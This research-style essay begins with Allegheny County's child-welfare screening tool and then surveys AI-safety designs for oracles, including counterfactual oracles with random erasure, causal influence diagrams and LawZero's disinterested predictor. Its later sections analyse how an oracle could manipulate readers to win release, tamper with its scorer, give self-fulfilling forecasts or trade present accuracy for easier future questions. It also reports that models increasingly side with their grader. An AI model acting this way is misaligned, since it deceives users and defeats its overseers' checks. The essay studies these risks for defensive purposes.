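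In November 2018 the county dropped the re-referral model, which estimated untreated risk, because re-referral was a poor measure of harm. High scores could reflect custody disputes, and the model tended to over-represent Black children because racial differences are greatest at the referral stage. Screeners also found its high-scoring calls less convincing as cases to investigate. When the developers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral model added nothing to the removal model.

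The tool now predicts E[Y¹ | X], the risk of court-ordered removal within two years if the county investigates. The second version was trained on 45,801 records of investigated children, out of 82,211 in all, so it has the same selective-labels problem as the lender's model. Families whom workers almost always screen out contribute little to the training data, and the few of them that do appear may have been investigated because of something alarming about the call that was not recorded.

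The target can also understate need. Suppose an investigation leads to drug treatment for a parent, and the child stays safely at home. The record shows no removal, so the model learns to give similar families a lower score, even if their children would be in serious danger without an investigation. Coston and colleagues describe the same bias at an earlier stage of the process.

The second version was not trained on outcomes the tool had influenced, because its data covered referrals up to July 2014 and outcomes up to July 2016, just before the county began using the tool. Later records reflect the tool's influence, because the software recommends an investigation for the highest scores and requires a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool narrowed the gap in removals between Black and white children by about 1.7 percentage points, or roughly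 half. Investigators never see the score, but it can affect removals by changing which families they visit. A model retrained on those removals would therefore partly learn from its own earlier scores.

Supervisors regularly overrule the recommendation, and in an early study they did so in about a quarter of cases. Some high-scoring families are therefore not investigated, which meets the positivity condition, but these are presumably the families that worry supervisors least.

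Hospital records can partly check the risk score without relying on social workers' judgement. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that the odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high for high-risk referrals as for others. They used cancer as a comparison, since abuse does not cause it, and found no strong link with the score overall. Among children who were not Black, however, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high for high-risk referrals (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43). The score may therefore also reflect differences in health or hospital use unrelated to maltreatment.

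Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the third version, in place since July 2019, as the most recent. Under the rules the county published in 2024, a score of 18 to 20 leads to a recommendation to investigate if the household includes a child under 16. A score of 12 or less leads to a recommendation to screen out if every child is at least 7. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes the tool as in use. It calls the score an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, which a reader could easily take to mean the risk if nobody investigates.

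## Can an AI oracle be trained only on answers nobody reads?

Allegheny's score influences what happens to families, but its training didn't reward that influence. If a more capable system were rewarded for the accuracy of predictions people had read, it could earn more reward by giving answers that make themselves true. AI safety researchers have studied this problem for oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. One proposal is to reward an oracle only when nobody reads its answer.

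### How a reward for accuracy can reward influence

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that predicts share prices and gets its reward after traders have acted on the prediction. If it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless within a week, and traders trust it enough, the company may quickly go bankrupt. The system would then get full reward for an accurate forecast.

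Several answers may each come true if announced. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. If the oracle says 10%, they hold back and the chance is 10%, but if it says 90%, they invest and the chance is 90%. An answer of 80% would also come true, though only precariously.

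All three answers are accurate, but a reward for accuracy can still favour some of them. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If announcing a probability p makes the actual chance of success p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for an answer of 10% or 90% and 0.16 for 80%. An oracle that maximised its reward would avoid 80% and be indifferent between the other two, although the founder would not be. If an answer of 0% made failure certain, its penalty would be zero, so the oracle would get a higher reward for it than for any of these.

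Naive retraining also leads to predictions that match the outcomes they influence, but it does so without comparing alternative predictions. The worry about oracles is that a system with a good model of its readers could choose among self-fulfilling predictions.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make a deliberately pessimistic assumption. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, which would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will always give such an answer. Better containment doesn't help, because the answer itself leads people to release the oracle.

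### Random erasure

Their solution is the counterfactual oracle. Someone asks it to predict a quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and it gives an answer, o. Occasionally, at random, an erasure occurs, and the answer goes to an automatic system without any person ever seeing it. The system waits for the real value of F, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

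If the operators always shut the oracle down without a reward, it would have no reason to manipulate them but no reason to answer well either. The occasional erasure gives it a reason to answer well. The reward is

I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if not. S is a proper scoring rule, which is a way of marking forecasts that gives the best average mark to a forecaster who reports the true expected value. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one example. If F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, a forecast of 6 has an average penalty of 4, and a forecast of 7 has an average penalty of 5.

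The oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E] + (1 − P(E)) × 0

The chance of erasure, P(E), does not depend on the answer, so the best answer is whichever one maximises the expected score when an erasure occurs. For squared error, that score is

E[−(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)²

Nobody reads an erased answer, so the answer cannot change the average of F or its variance. The oracle controls only how far o is from E[F | E], and it gets the most reward by setting

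o = E[F | E]

This is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that would persuade people to release the oracle gets no reward when they read it and probably scores badly when they don't.

The result holds for any proper scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the general formula S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o), where g is any smooth, strictly convex (upward-curving) function. If μ is the true expected value of F, the expected score is the height at μ of the tangent to g at o. This tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at o, so the expected score is highest when o equals μ.

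Erasure is a form of randomized holdout, and E[F | E] is the expected outcome without the score. Unlike in the pre-eclampsia holdout, the oracle still produces an answer for each erased case, so that the automatic system can grade it. A second difference is that hiding the answer removes any reward for having influence, as well as keeping that influence out of the data.

The drawback is also similar, because users lose the answers to some of their questions. Making erasures rarer slows learning but does not change the best answer, since the probability of erasure, P(E), only scales the reward. If 1% of answers are erased, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples.

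The design can handle more than single numbers. The operators can ask many questions at once and add up the scores. They can also ask which of several outcomes is most likely and how likely it is, provided that g is an increasing function. The oracle then gets the highest expected score by naming the most likely outcome. With g(o) = o², for example, an oracle that names an outcome with a 50% chance and reports that chance honestly has an expected score of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for an outcome with a 30% chance.

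However, the automatic system must be able to find out the right answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure.

They also propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle. People always read its answers, but it can choose only from a short list thought to be safe. This makes escape less likely, but the oracle can still choose an answer because people reading it will make it true.

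### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested random erasure on 26 invented companies. When nobody sees a forecast, the companies make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When investors and customers see one, they react to it, and a company that would have made b makes 0.7b + 0.6p instead, where p is the published forecast.

The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took a company as input, forecast that company's profit, and learned only from erased episodes. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not.

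For example, if a company makes a profit of 6 when nobody reads the forecast, the network learns to answer 6. But when people read that forecast, the profit rises to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 6 | 16.2 |

The only forecast that comes true when published is 10.5. Naive retraining would move the forecast from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and eventually settle at 10.5. The counterfactual oracle stays at 6, so every forecast it publishes is too low. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the mean squared error on published forecasts levels off at about 19. This is a typical error of 4.4, compared with an average profit of 12.5 when nobody reads the forecast.

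A proper scoring rule does not prevent manipulation by itself. In the same example, setting g(o) = o² in the general formula gives a score of 2oF − o², which differs from the negative squared error only by F². If nobody reads the answer, the oracle cannot affect F², and both rules make 6 the best answer. If people do read it, a forecast of 10.5 is exactly right and scores 110.25, but a forecast of 20 scores 248 even though it misses by 3.8. Higher forecasts raise profits, which raise the score, so the oracle would gain by forecasting as high as it could.

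The experiment confirms that ordinary training can find E[F | E] when the oracle has not influenced the outcomes used for training. This is unsurprising because each company's unread profit was fixed and the network only had to memorise 26 numbers. It had no information about its readers and could not have planned to manipulate them. Armstrong and O'Rourke also did not train a second network on published forecasts for comparison. The experiment therefore illustrates the gap between the two kinds of accuracy well, but it provides little evidence about how a capable system would behave.

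### Drawing training episodes at random from deployment

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar procedure by starting from a more ordinary machine learning problem. His essay on the website Arbital, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, begins with the usual practice of collecting labelled examples, training a system on them and then deploying it. The world may change after training, and the system may have learned patterns that held only in the training examples.

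His remedy, counterfactual oversight, is to keep training during deployment on a random subset of real cases. After the system makes each decision, chance determines whether an evaluator will label that case for training. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't tell training from deployment, so if it behaves well in one, it should behave well in the other. Christiano expects methods that need fewer resources to be enough in most cases. He values the procedure mainly as evidence that these problems need not become insurmountable as systems grow more powerful.

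The guarantee applies to average behaviour and is weak for rare failures. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, ten of them disastrous, and evaluators check a random 1%. There is about a 90% chance that they check none of the ten.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) connected counterfactual oracles to online supervised learning. In Dai's account, "erasure" means that an episode has been randomly selected for training. The learning is supervised because the system learns from the distance between its answer and a correct label. It is online because it continues during use, so the system can adjust as the world changes.

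Wei Dai adds that the label must be independent of the oracle's answer, which random selection alone does not ensure. The answer therefore has to stay in a protected system until the label exists. People may read the question while they produce the label, but they must not see the answer. Without this condition, a developer could choose share-price forecasts at random for training, let traders read them all, and still reward forecasts that came true because traders believed them.

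This version is easier to build because it uses standard methods, but it changes what the derivation establishes. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle that maximises a stated reward and work out its best answer. A developer who trains a neural network on that reward cannot be sure the network will pursue it. Wei Dai lists this among the problems counterfactual oracles leave open.

### Diagrams of the oracle's incentives

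Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, then at DeepMind, compare the designs with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams use arrows to show cause and effect among a system's decisions, its rewards and the facts about the world that connect them. In ordinary supervised learning, arrows run from both the answer and the state of the world to the reward, but not from the answer to the world. The share-price system has that extra arrow, which creates a path from the answer through the world to the reward. This gives the system both an incentive to influence the world and the ability to do so.

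The diagram of the counterfactual oracle contains two copies of the world, an actual one where people read the answer and react to it, and a counterfactual one where nobody reads it. The reward depends only on the answer and the counterfactual world, so the answer can no longer affect the reward through people's reactions.

A developer can't observe, for the same question, both what happens when people read the answer and what happens when they don't. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes a practical training procedure in which a biased coin puts each question into one of two modes. In "read" mode, people see the answer and the reward is always zero, so the system can influence the world but gains nothing from it. In "reward" mode, the system would gain from influencing the world but can't, because nobody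 sees its answer.

The diagrams make a hidden assumption easy to spot, because a single missing arrow can change the conclusion. For example, if an erased answer could leak to a trader, the diagram for reward mode would need an arrow from the answer to the world. But the method assumes that the system knows its situation and acts as if it were maximising its reward. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues accept that analysing systems this way can miss other dangers, such as those from a system that has limited reasoning ability or changes after training.

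### Erasing answers only in a model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes an oracle that never withholds an answer from its users. The oracle uses two models. The "learning world" represents reality, where people read its answers, and the oracle learns how the world works from the record of what has happened there. It then builds a "planning world" in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would best predict events in the planning world and displays that answer in the real one.

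In the company example, this oracle should also answer 6, and users would still get every forecast. But Holtman points out that the planning world consists entirely of blank screens, which never appear in the real record. This violates the positivity condition used in analyzing logged decisions.

The companies show how the oracle could go wrong. If people have seen every forecast, the record shows that a company's profit is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast. A learner that treated a blank screen as a forecast of zero would predict a profit of 4.2 when no forecast is shown. The true figure is 6, because showing no forecast affects profit differently from showing a forecast of zero. Hardt's method of comparing successive refits would also give 4.2.

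Holtman describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures as exploration that supplies the missing data. He also suggests learning from times when people received an answer to an unrelated question. A forecast for a bakery probably reveals nothing about a shipping company, so the shipping company's profit at that time shows what happens without a forecast for it. Users don't lose answers this way, but the method works only if the two questions are unrelated.

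An even simpler approach is to ask a hypothetical question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which set out a design called Scientist AI, suggests asking for the probability of an event assuming the AI's output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. The paper warns that if this assumption contradicts the training data, any probability could seem valid. It also suggests having a second copy of the system assess whether revealing the first copy's answer would cause harm.

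Developers could also test whether a model favours answers that make themselves true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes telling a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. Developers would check whether the model tends to predict simple experiments, whose results are easier to forecast, then repeat the test after telling the model that people will ignore its answer.

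### LawZero's disinterested predictor

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing the Scientist AI design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle already wants a reward and design the setup so that manipulation doesn't increase that reward, whereas Bengio and colleagues hope to train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences about the world at all.

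The predictor learns from a fixed dataset that records direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and almost everything else as claims made by particular sources. For example, an article stating that a drug works is recorded as the fact that its author said so. Whether the drug works is a separate, unobserved fact whose probability the predictor must estimate. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating what people say, including any goals they express.

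The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows mathematically from a chosen starting belief and the dataset. The training penalty is zero only if the predictor matches this target on every question. Training may not reward or select a predictor because of what its answers cause, or would cause, after release. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out saving several versions of a model and keeping the one whose published forecasts turned out best.

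Developers may add later outcomes to a larger dataset and train a new predictor on it. This resembles naive retraining, but the predictor has to treat its own published answers as causes of what follows. If a company made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, the predictor can attribute part of the 7.8 to the forecast. Bengio and colleagues suggest helping it learn such effects by adding data from small artificial situations in which predictions influence outcomes.

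A published answer should remain the predictor's estimate once it takes account of the publication. If Q(y | x) is the predicted probability of y given the facts x, an answer q should satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where "do" marks an action that someone takes, as opposed to a fact that they observe. Applied to the company example, this rule gives 10.5 instead of 6. The same predictor could also estimate what would happen if it published nothing, which is 6.

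When several answers satisfy the rule, as in the startup example, ordinary software outside the predictor chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. The software also withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a range. For simple questions where a higher answer never lowers the outcome, the range runs from the outcome with no information to the self-confirming answer reached by asking repeatedly. For the company, the range would be 6 to 10.5 if people react to ranges much as they do to single forecasts.

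### What LawZero's paper proves

Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior is "consequence-invariant". Roughly, if two possible futures are symmetric under the starting belief, swapping them everywhere also swaps the predictions, so the predictor cannot favour one over the other.

They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The predictor publishes the probability of an upward move, and any published probability from 25% to 75% comes true. A predictor could use this to steer the number towards 5, by publishing 75% whenever it was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above, and every forecast would be accurate. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because any pull towards 5 on one side of zero requires an equal pull towards −5 on the other. But it could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore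 depends on how symmetrical the situation is. (If the number moved up half the time when nobody published a forecast, a counterfactual oracle would always answer 50%.)

The main safety theorem concerns predictors that have not yet reached the ideal target. It calls a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount. The theorem groups predictors into bands with similar training penalties and proves that, at every step of training,

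P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

The proof adds up the bands in a few lines, and the strength of the result depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. But errors in a trained model are rarely independent. One mistaken belief, such as that flattery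 is harmless, could lead it to approve thousands of bad messages. The paper presents the calculation only as an indication of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

For C, they argue that training should not favor dangerous predictors, because it never receives a signal about the consequences of deployment. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes it rather than proves it. They acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove it. Random sampling would be especially uninformative about well-trained predictors, since an untrained network almost never performs that well by chance.

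A separate result, which does not need C or R, is that the finished system is safe if training eventually reaches the Bayesian posterior and that posterior is safe behind the guardrail. This still assumes that the dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. Neither result covers deliberate misuse, agents that someone builds around the predictor, or errors caused by missing data. The paper makes a theoretical case for a design and reports no experiments with a trained predictor.

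### Random erasure and fixed data compared

| Design | Source of information about unread answers | Published forecast for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and O'Rourke | Random erasures in the real world | 6 |
| Holtman | Extrapolation within a model | 6, if the model extrapolates correctly |
| Bengio and colleagues | A causal model learned from fixed data | 10.5 |

Random erasure prevents the effects of published answers from influencing what the predictor learns by training it only on answers nobody reads. LawZero's method does so by fixing the training data before the predictor answers anything. Its users therefore lose no answers to random erasure, although the guardrail may withhold some, and they get forecasts that account for their own reactions. But the method relies on a causal model to separate a forecast's effect from other influences on the outcome, which randomization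 could do without such a model.

The two methods are compatible. An organisation using LawZero's predictor could withhold a few harmless answers at random, record what happened, and add those records to its next predictor's dataset. The new predictor would have direct evidence of what happens when an answer is withheld, and the current one would still gain nothing from the results.

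## What does erasing answers leave unsolved?

Random erasure is meant to train an oracle on what happens when people don't see its answer. The method works for the 26 companies because there is only one oracle, nobody is surprised when an answer is missing, and the small network being trained has no plans of its own. Each of these three conditions could fail in practice.

### Several oracles

Suppose three firms each run a counterfactual oracle that forecasts the same company's profit, and each firm erases 1% of its answers. When one firm erases a forecast, investors can usually still read the other two. The firm then trains its oracle on a profit that the other two forecasts have changed.

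If the firms make their random draws independently, all three oracles' answers are erased on only one question in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Among the cases one oracle learns from, the other two answers are both erased only once in 10,000. The company in the earlier example makes 6 if nobody reads a forecast, and 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast if somebody does. If investors react to three matching forecasts as they would to one, each oracle learns to answer about 10.5. Naive retraining leads to the same number, even though each oracle trains only on cases where its own answer was erased before anyone read it.

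In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices given the other's published forecast, so the two keep adjusting until they reach forecasts that come true when people read them. Neither oracle can raise its score by steering prices, because nobody reads the answers it is scored on. But when several forecasts would come true if published, as in the startup example, nobody has chosen which one the oracles will settle on.

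The best remedy is for all three firms to use the same random number to decide when to erase an answer. Their answers are then erased on the same questions, and each oracle learns to answer 6. Each firm still erases only 1% of its answers, but investors can no longer turn to a rival's forecast when that happens. The firms would have to cooperate, include any newcomer, and agree on which questions cover the same subject. A firm acting alone could reward its oracle only when the other two firms' answers happened to be erased as well, but 100,000 questions would then yield an average of 0.1 scored cases instead of 1,000.

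People can cause the same problem by asking again after an erasure, so Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of two oracles' answers. The users want to know E[F | E₁, E₂], the expected outcome if neither answer has influence. If they consult the second oracle whenever the first oracle's answer is erased, the first oracle's best answer becomes E[F | E₁], which includes the second oracle's influence. In the company example, the second oracle answers 6, investors read this, and the profit rises to 7.8. The first oracle therefore learns to answer about 7.8. If the users also consulted a third oracle whenever the second's answer was erased, the first would learn to answer about 8.9, and with enough additional oracles its answer would rise to about 10.5.

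This rule is hard to enforce. Rubi and Johannes expect people to ask important questions repeatedly in different words, and the answer to one question can reveal the answer to another. Software could group related questions and erase their answers together, but it would have to recognise every such connection.

An oracle could instead describe a world in which it does not exist. Rubi and Johannes point out that people in that world would have a reason to build another oracle. A world where oracles are impossible avoids this problem, but it may be too different from ours to be informative, and no random draw can produce examples of it. Rubi and Johannes also suggest imagining that a much simpler oracle, with fixed probabilities, has replaced the real one. LawZero's safety theorem covers a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave interacting predictors to future work, so the theorem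 does not settle the matter.

This problem can arise with ordinary hospital scores. Suppose a hospital has two scores for the same disease and independently withholds each from a random 3% of patients, and doctors treat according to whichever score they can see. Only 0.09% of patients have neither score. Most patients in each holdout are therefore treated according to the other score, so in the earlier worked example both scores would drift towards 36% instead of the 40% that usual care produces. The same problem arises when a doctor finds a score missing and looks up a similar one online.

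### When silence is unusual

People who expect an answer may react to its absence. Suppose investors expect a forecast every Monday, and when one is missing, some suspect bad news and sell their shares. The company might have made 6 if the oracle had never existed, but makes 5 after a missing forecast. E[F | E] is then 5, so the oracle learns to predict an outcome that the erasure itself changed.

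Erasing answers less often preserves more of them but makes each missing answer more surprising. The operators could reduce the surprise by announcing that a certain share of forecasts will always be missing, and by erasing enough of them for people to get used to it. They could also add questions that no user had asked and hide all the answers to them. Nobody would miss those answers, but the oracle would then train on different questions from the ones it answers in use, which random selection was supposed to prevent.

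Rare erasures slow learning, so the oracle may also keep giving outdated answers for some time after the world changes. Wei Dai warns that an oracle built with current methods might perform very badly, and possibly in harmful ways, while it adjusts.

Training on historical records first would supply many more cases, but the oracle influenced none of the recorded outcomes. A model that predicts what will happen therefore scores as well on them as one that predicts what would happen without its answer. Erased episodes can distinguish between the two, because they come from questions whose answers people would normally have read. A model that answers 10.5 on the assumption that people will read its answer will be off by 4.5 when the operators erase it.

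Clinical holdouts share this weakness, since a doctor used to seeing a score may order extra tests when it is missing. A lender's random approvals are less vulnerable, because applicants who don't know their approval was random have no reason to behave differently.

### Which questions suit an unread answer

Even a perfect prediction of what would happen if nobody read it may be the wrong thing to publish. Heitzig objects that anyone who asks what would happen if they never learned the answer makes that premise false by reading the answer. In his numerical version of the startup example, the company has a 40% chance of success if the oracle outputs nothing. A counterfactual oracle would therefore output 40%, but once people read this, the chance would fall to about 31%. Publishing 31% instead would lower the chance to about 23%, and further corrections would lower it to 10%.

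Predicting what would happen if nobody read the forecast is an advantage for warnings. Holtman notes that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want its predictions to prevent themselves from coming true. Suppose a city asks how many people a flood will kill. If the oracle answers that 200 would die if nobody read the forecast, the city has a reason to evacuate. If the number had to stay true after publication, there might be no valid answer, because a forecast of 200 deaths would prompt an evacuation that saved everyone, while a forecast of zero would persuade people to stay. But an emergency planner who wants to know how many people will need shelter after the warning needs a forecast that accounts for how people react to it.

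Some answers remain correct when people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle's answer is published. They introduced this condition for their low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people always read, but it also helps identify safe uses of a counterfactual oracle. If the counterfactual oracle published forecasts for all 26 companies, each company would make 1.3 times its forecast, so the amounts would be wrong but the ranking would still be right.

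The operators must also be able to grade an answer without anyone reading it. This is easy for a share price but much harder for advice on how to reorganise a hospital, because someone would have to read the advice to judge it or carry it out. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a similar difficulty in choosing a research project to fund. They suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random alternative, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. But they propose this for the low-bandwidth oracle, and the people running the projects could learn which one the oracle had picked and work harder on it.

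In Wei Dai's version, a person can write the correct answer without seeing the oracle's. This lets the oracle be graded on questions of judgement, but it trains the oracle to predict what that person would say rather than to give better advice. Dai also worries that an imperfect prediction of a person might amount to a humanlike agent with non-human values.

As with a clinical holdout, scoring also has to wait for the outcome, so an oracle asked about 2040 can't be scored until 2040.

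### Tampering with the scorer

Unlike a heart-risk score, which cannot plan to interfere with hospital records, a sufficiently capable oracle might try to interfere with the machine that grades it. Wei Dai argued in 2019 that an oracle could not cheat if only a secure program saw its erased answer and measured how far it was from the correct one. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical machine, which the oracle might find a way to affect. He wrote that making the scorer harder to hack has the same weakness as confining a dangerous AI, because "you're still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you."

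Dai replied that this simple scorer seemed much less risky than ordinary reinforcement learning, or than seeing the oracle's answers before writing the correct ones. Paul Christiano added that gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its error, would not optimise for hacking the scorer. He thought the issue belonged to inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its developers trained it on.

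Dai explained that this problem is hard because training scores do not distinguish a network that tries to bring its answer close to the correct one from a network that tries to make the scorer record a small error. The two behave identically in every training episode in which neither can cheat. He soon realised that even the first network could be dangerous, since it could also bring the two answers closer by changing the correct one. The developers would need a network that ignores any influence it might have on the correct answer, and he thought this was a rather unnatural kind of system for training to produce. He added a note to his original post saying that he had changed his mind.

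The causal diagram by Everitt and colleagues, in which the oracle has no incentive to influence its readers, is only a partial solution. It assumes that the oracle can't affect its scorer, which only good engineering can ensure. The scorer's data could also be compromised. Dai describes an oracle that predicts a hostile government or another AI will take control of its rewards, and gives answers that benefit that future controller.

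*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes a simple test for this kind of behaviour. Researchers would tell a model that printing a certain meaningless string will alter its own computer in a way that serves its objective, then see whether the model prints the string.

### Aims that reach beyond the episode

Erasure removes the reward for influencing the outcome of the current question. But an oracle that optimized for its scores on later questions could still use published answers to steer people towards easier questions. Rubi and Johannes point out that counterfactual oracles have this problem too.

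Suppose a slightly false answer loses the oracle 1 point if the operators erase and score it. If people read it instead, the next 1,000 questions become easier, and the oracle would earn 0.01 more points on each one that is scored. If the operators erase and score 1% of answers, the false answer loses 0.01 points on average and gains about 0.1 points later, because about 10 of the next 1,000 answers are scored. Erasing fewer answers would not discourage the oracle from answering falsely, because it would reduce the loss and the later gain by about the same proportion.

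In the same 2019 discussion, a commenter named Ofer argued that training could produce such a system, and gave the example of an imaginary algorithm that replaces all of a model's parameters with random ones whenever the model fails at a task, and otherwise changes nothing. A model that survives for a long time under this algorithm must be good at succeeding repeatedly, perhaps by making its own future tasks easier. Dai replied that gradient descent should have the opposite effect. It calculates each adjustment from the current episode's error, so it should discourage behaviour that makes the current answer worse for the sake of later ones. Ofer agreed and retracted the argument for gradient descent, but thought it might still apply to evolutionary algorithms. Christiano added that most commonly used algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimising reward within each episode.

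The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger was less reassured because he thought a system that cares about all its episodes might be simpler, or easier for training to find, than one that stops caring at a boundary set by its developers. Dai thought gradient descent would gradually remove any concern for later episodes. Hubinger replied that standard reinforcement learning has a setting for how much a system values later steps within an episode, but none for how much it values later episodes.

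Both arguments can be right. Gradient descent would discourage the false answer in the example above, because that answer loses a point whenever the operators score it. But it would not discourage a farsighted oracle that answered accurately throughout training and waited for a better opportunity. Rubi and Johannes think training may well produce a system whose goals concern only the current question, but they know of no way to make this more likely. LawZero's predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes longer plans harder, but Bengio and colleagues accept that its network could still contain an aim that its stated reasoning does not reveal.

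Experiments on very simple learners support Dai and Ofer's distinction between training methods. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had a learner predict two random numbers that each averaged zero. The best prediction for both was zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one number removed the randomness from the other at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but reduces the next error by 1 if the other number has a variance of 1.

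Learners trained with plain gradient descent did not exploit this opportunity. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners often made worse predictions in the present to reduce later errors.

A second test used a game in which cooperating lost the player half a point immediately but earned a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learners to maximize only the current round's score. Even so, a common method called Q-learning cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, without any population-based training. Its current move tended to match its previous one, so cooperation looked more rewarding in the current round than it was.

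Moving the learners between copies of the environment greatly reduced the problem in both tests, because each learner left before it could benefit from its earlier choices. The same method did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further.

This result did not depend on the learners planning, so part of it applies to hospitals and banks. Suppose a hospital trains 20 versions of a score on a clean holdout, uses them all, and keeps the one whose predictions turn out most accurate. The hospital may select a version that makes its own predictions come true, even though the training data did not reward this.

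### Self-fulfilling answers that training never rewarded

A capable model might use its general knowledge of investors to work out which forecasts would be self-fulfilling, even if it had never been rewarded for making one. Rubi and Johannes argue that training an oracle on historical data does not determine how it will behave once its answers can affect outcomes.

This objection is weaker against random erasure, which penalises such answers. The penalty works only if the oracle can't predict which answers the operators will erase. If the operators never erase answers to urgent questions, for example, the oracle could learn to answer those questions differently.

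Erasing answers may also fail when several firms use copies of the same model. Suppose three firms use identical oracles and make independent draws to decide whether to erase each answer. One oracle might predict that the other two will give the same answer it does, and that investors will read theirs even if its own is erased. Its choice of answer would then be evidence about the outcome, so it might choose a self-fulfilling forecast. Rubi and Johannes call such an oracle "acausal" because it takes into account connections between its answer and the world that its answer does not cause. A shared draw would remove this incentive by hiding all the copies' answers whenever any of them was scored.

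### Evidence from language models

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a language model with random erasure. The nearest evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI of whether models do what they believe their grader rewards. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents that gave them new beliefs about the grader's preferences. If a model starts using a certain code style after being trained to believe that the grader prefers it, the model may simply assume that users like it too. The researchers therefore taught each model that the grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another.

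They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more often with the grader. Armstrong and O'Rourke's derivation assumes an oracle that pursues its reward, and this result makes that assumption more realistic. It also makes Turner's objection more serious, because a system that pursues its reward has a motive to tamper with the scorer. But the study measured only which preferences the models followed. It did not test whether they would tamper with a scorer or sacrifice accuracy now for higher scores later. In addition, Dai's version of the oracle would use supervised learning, which might not produce the same tendency.
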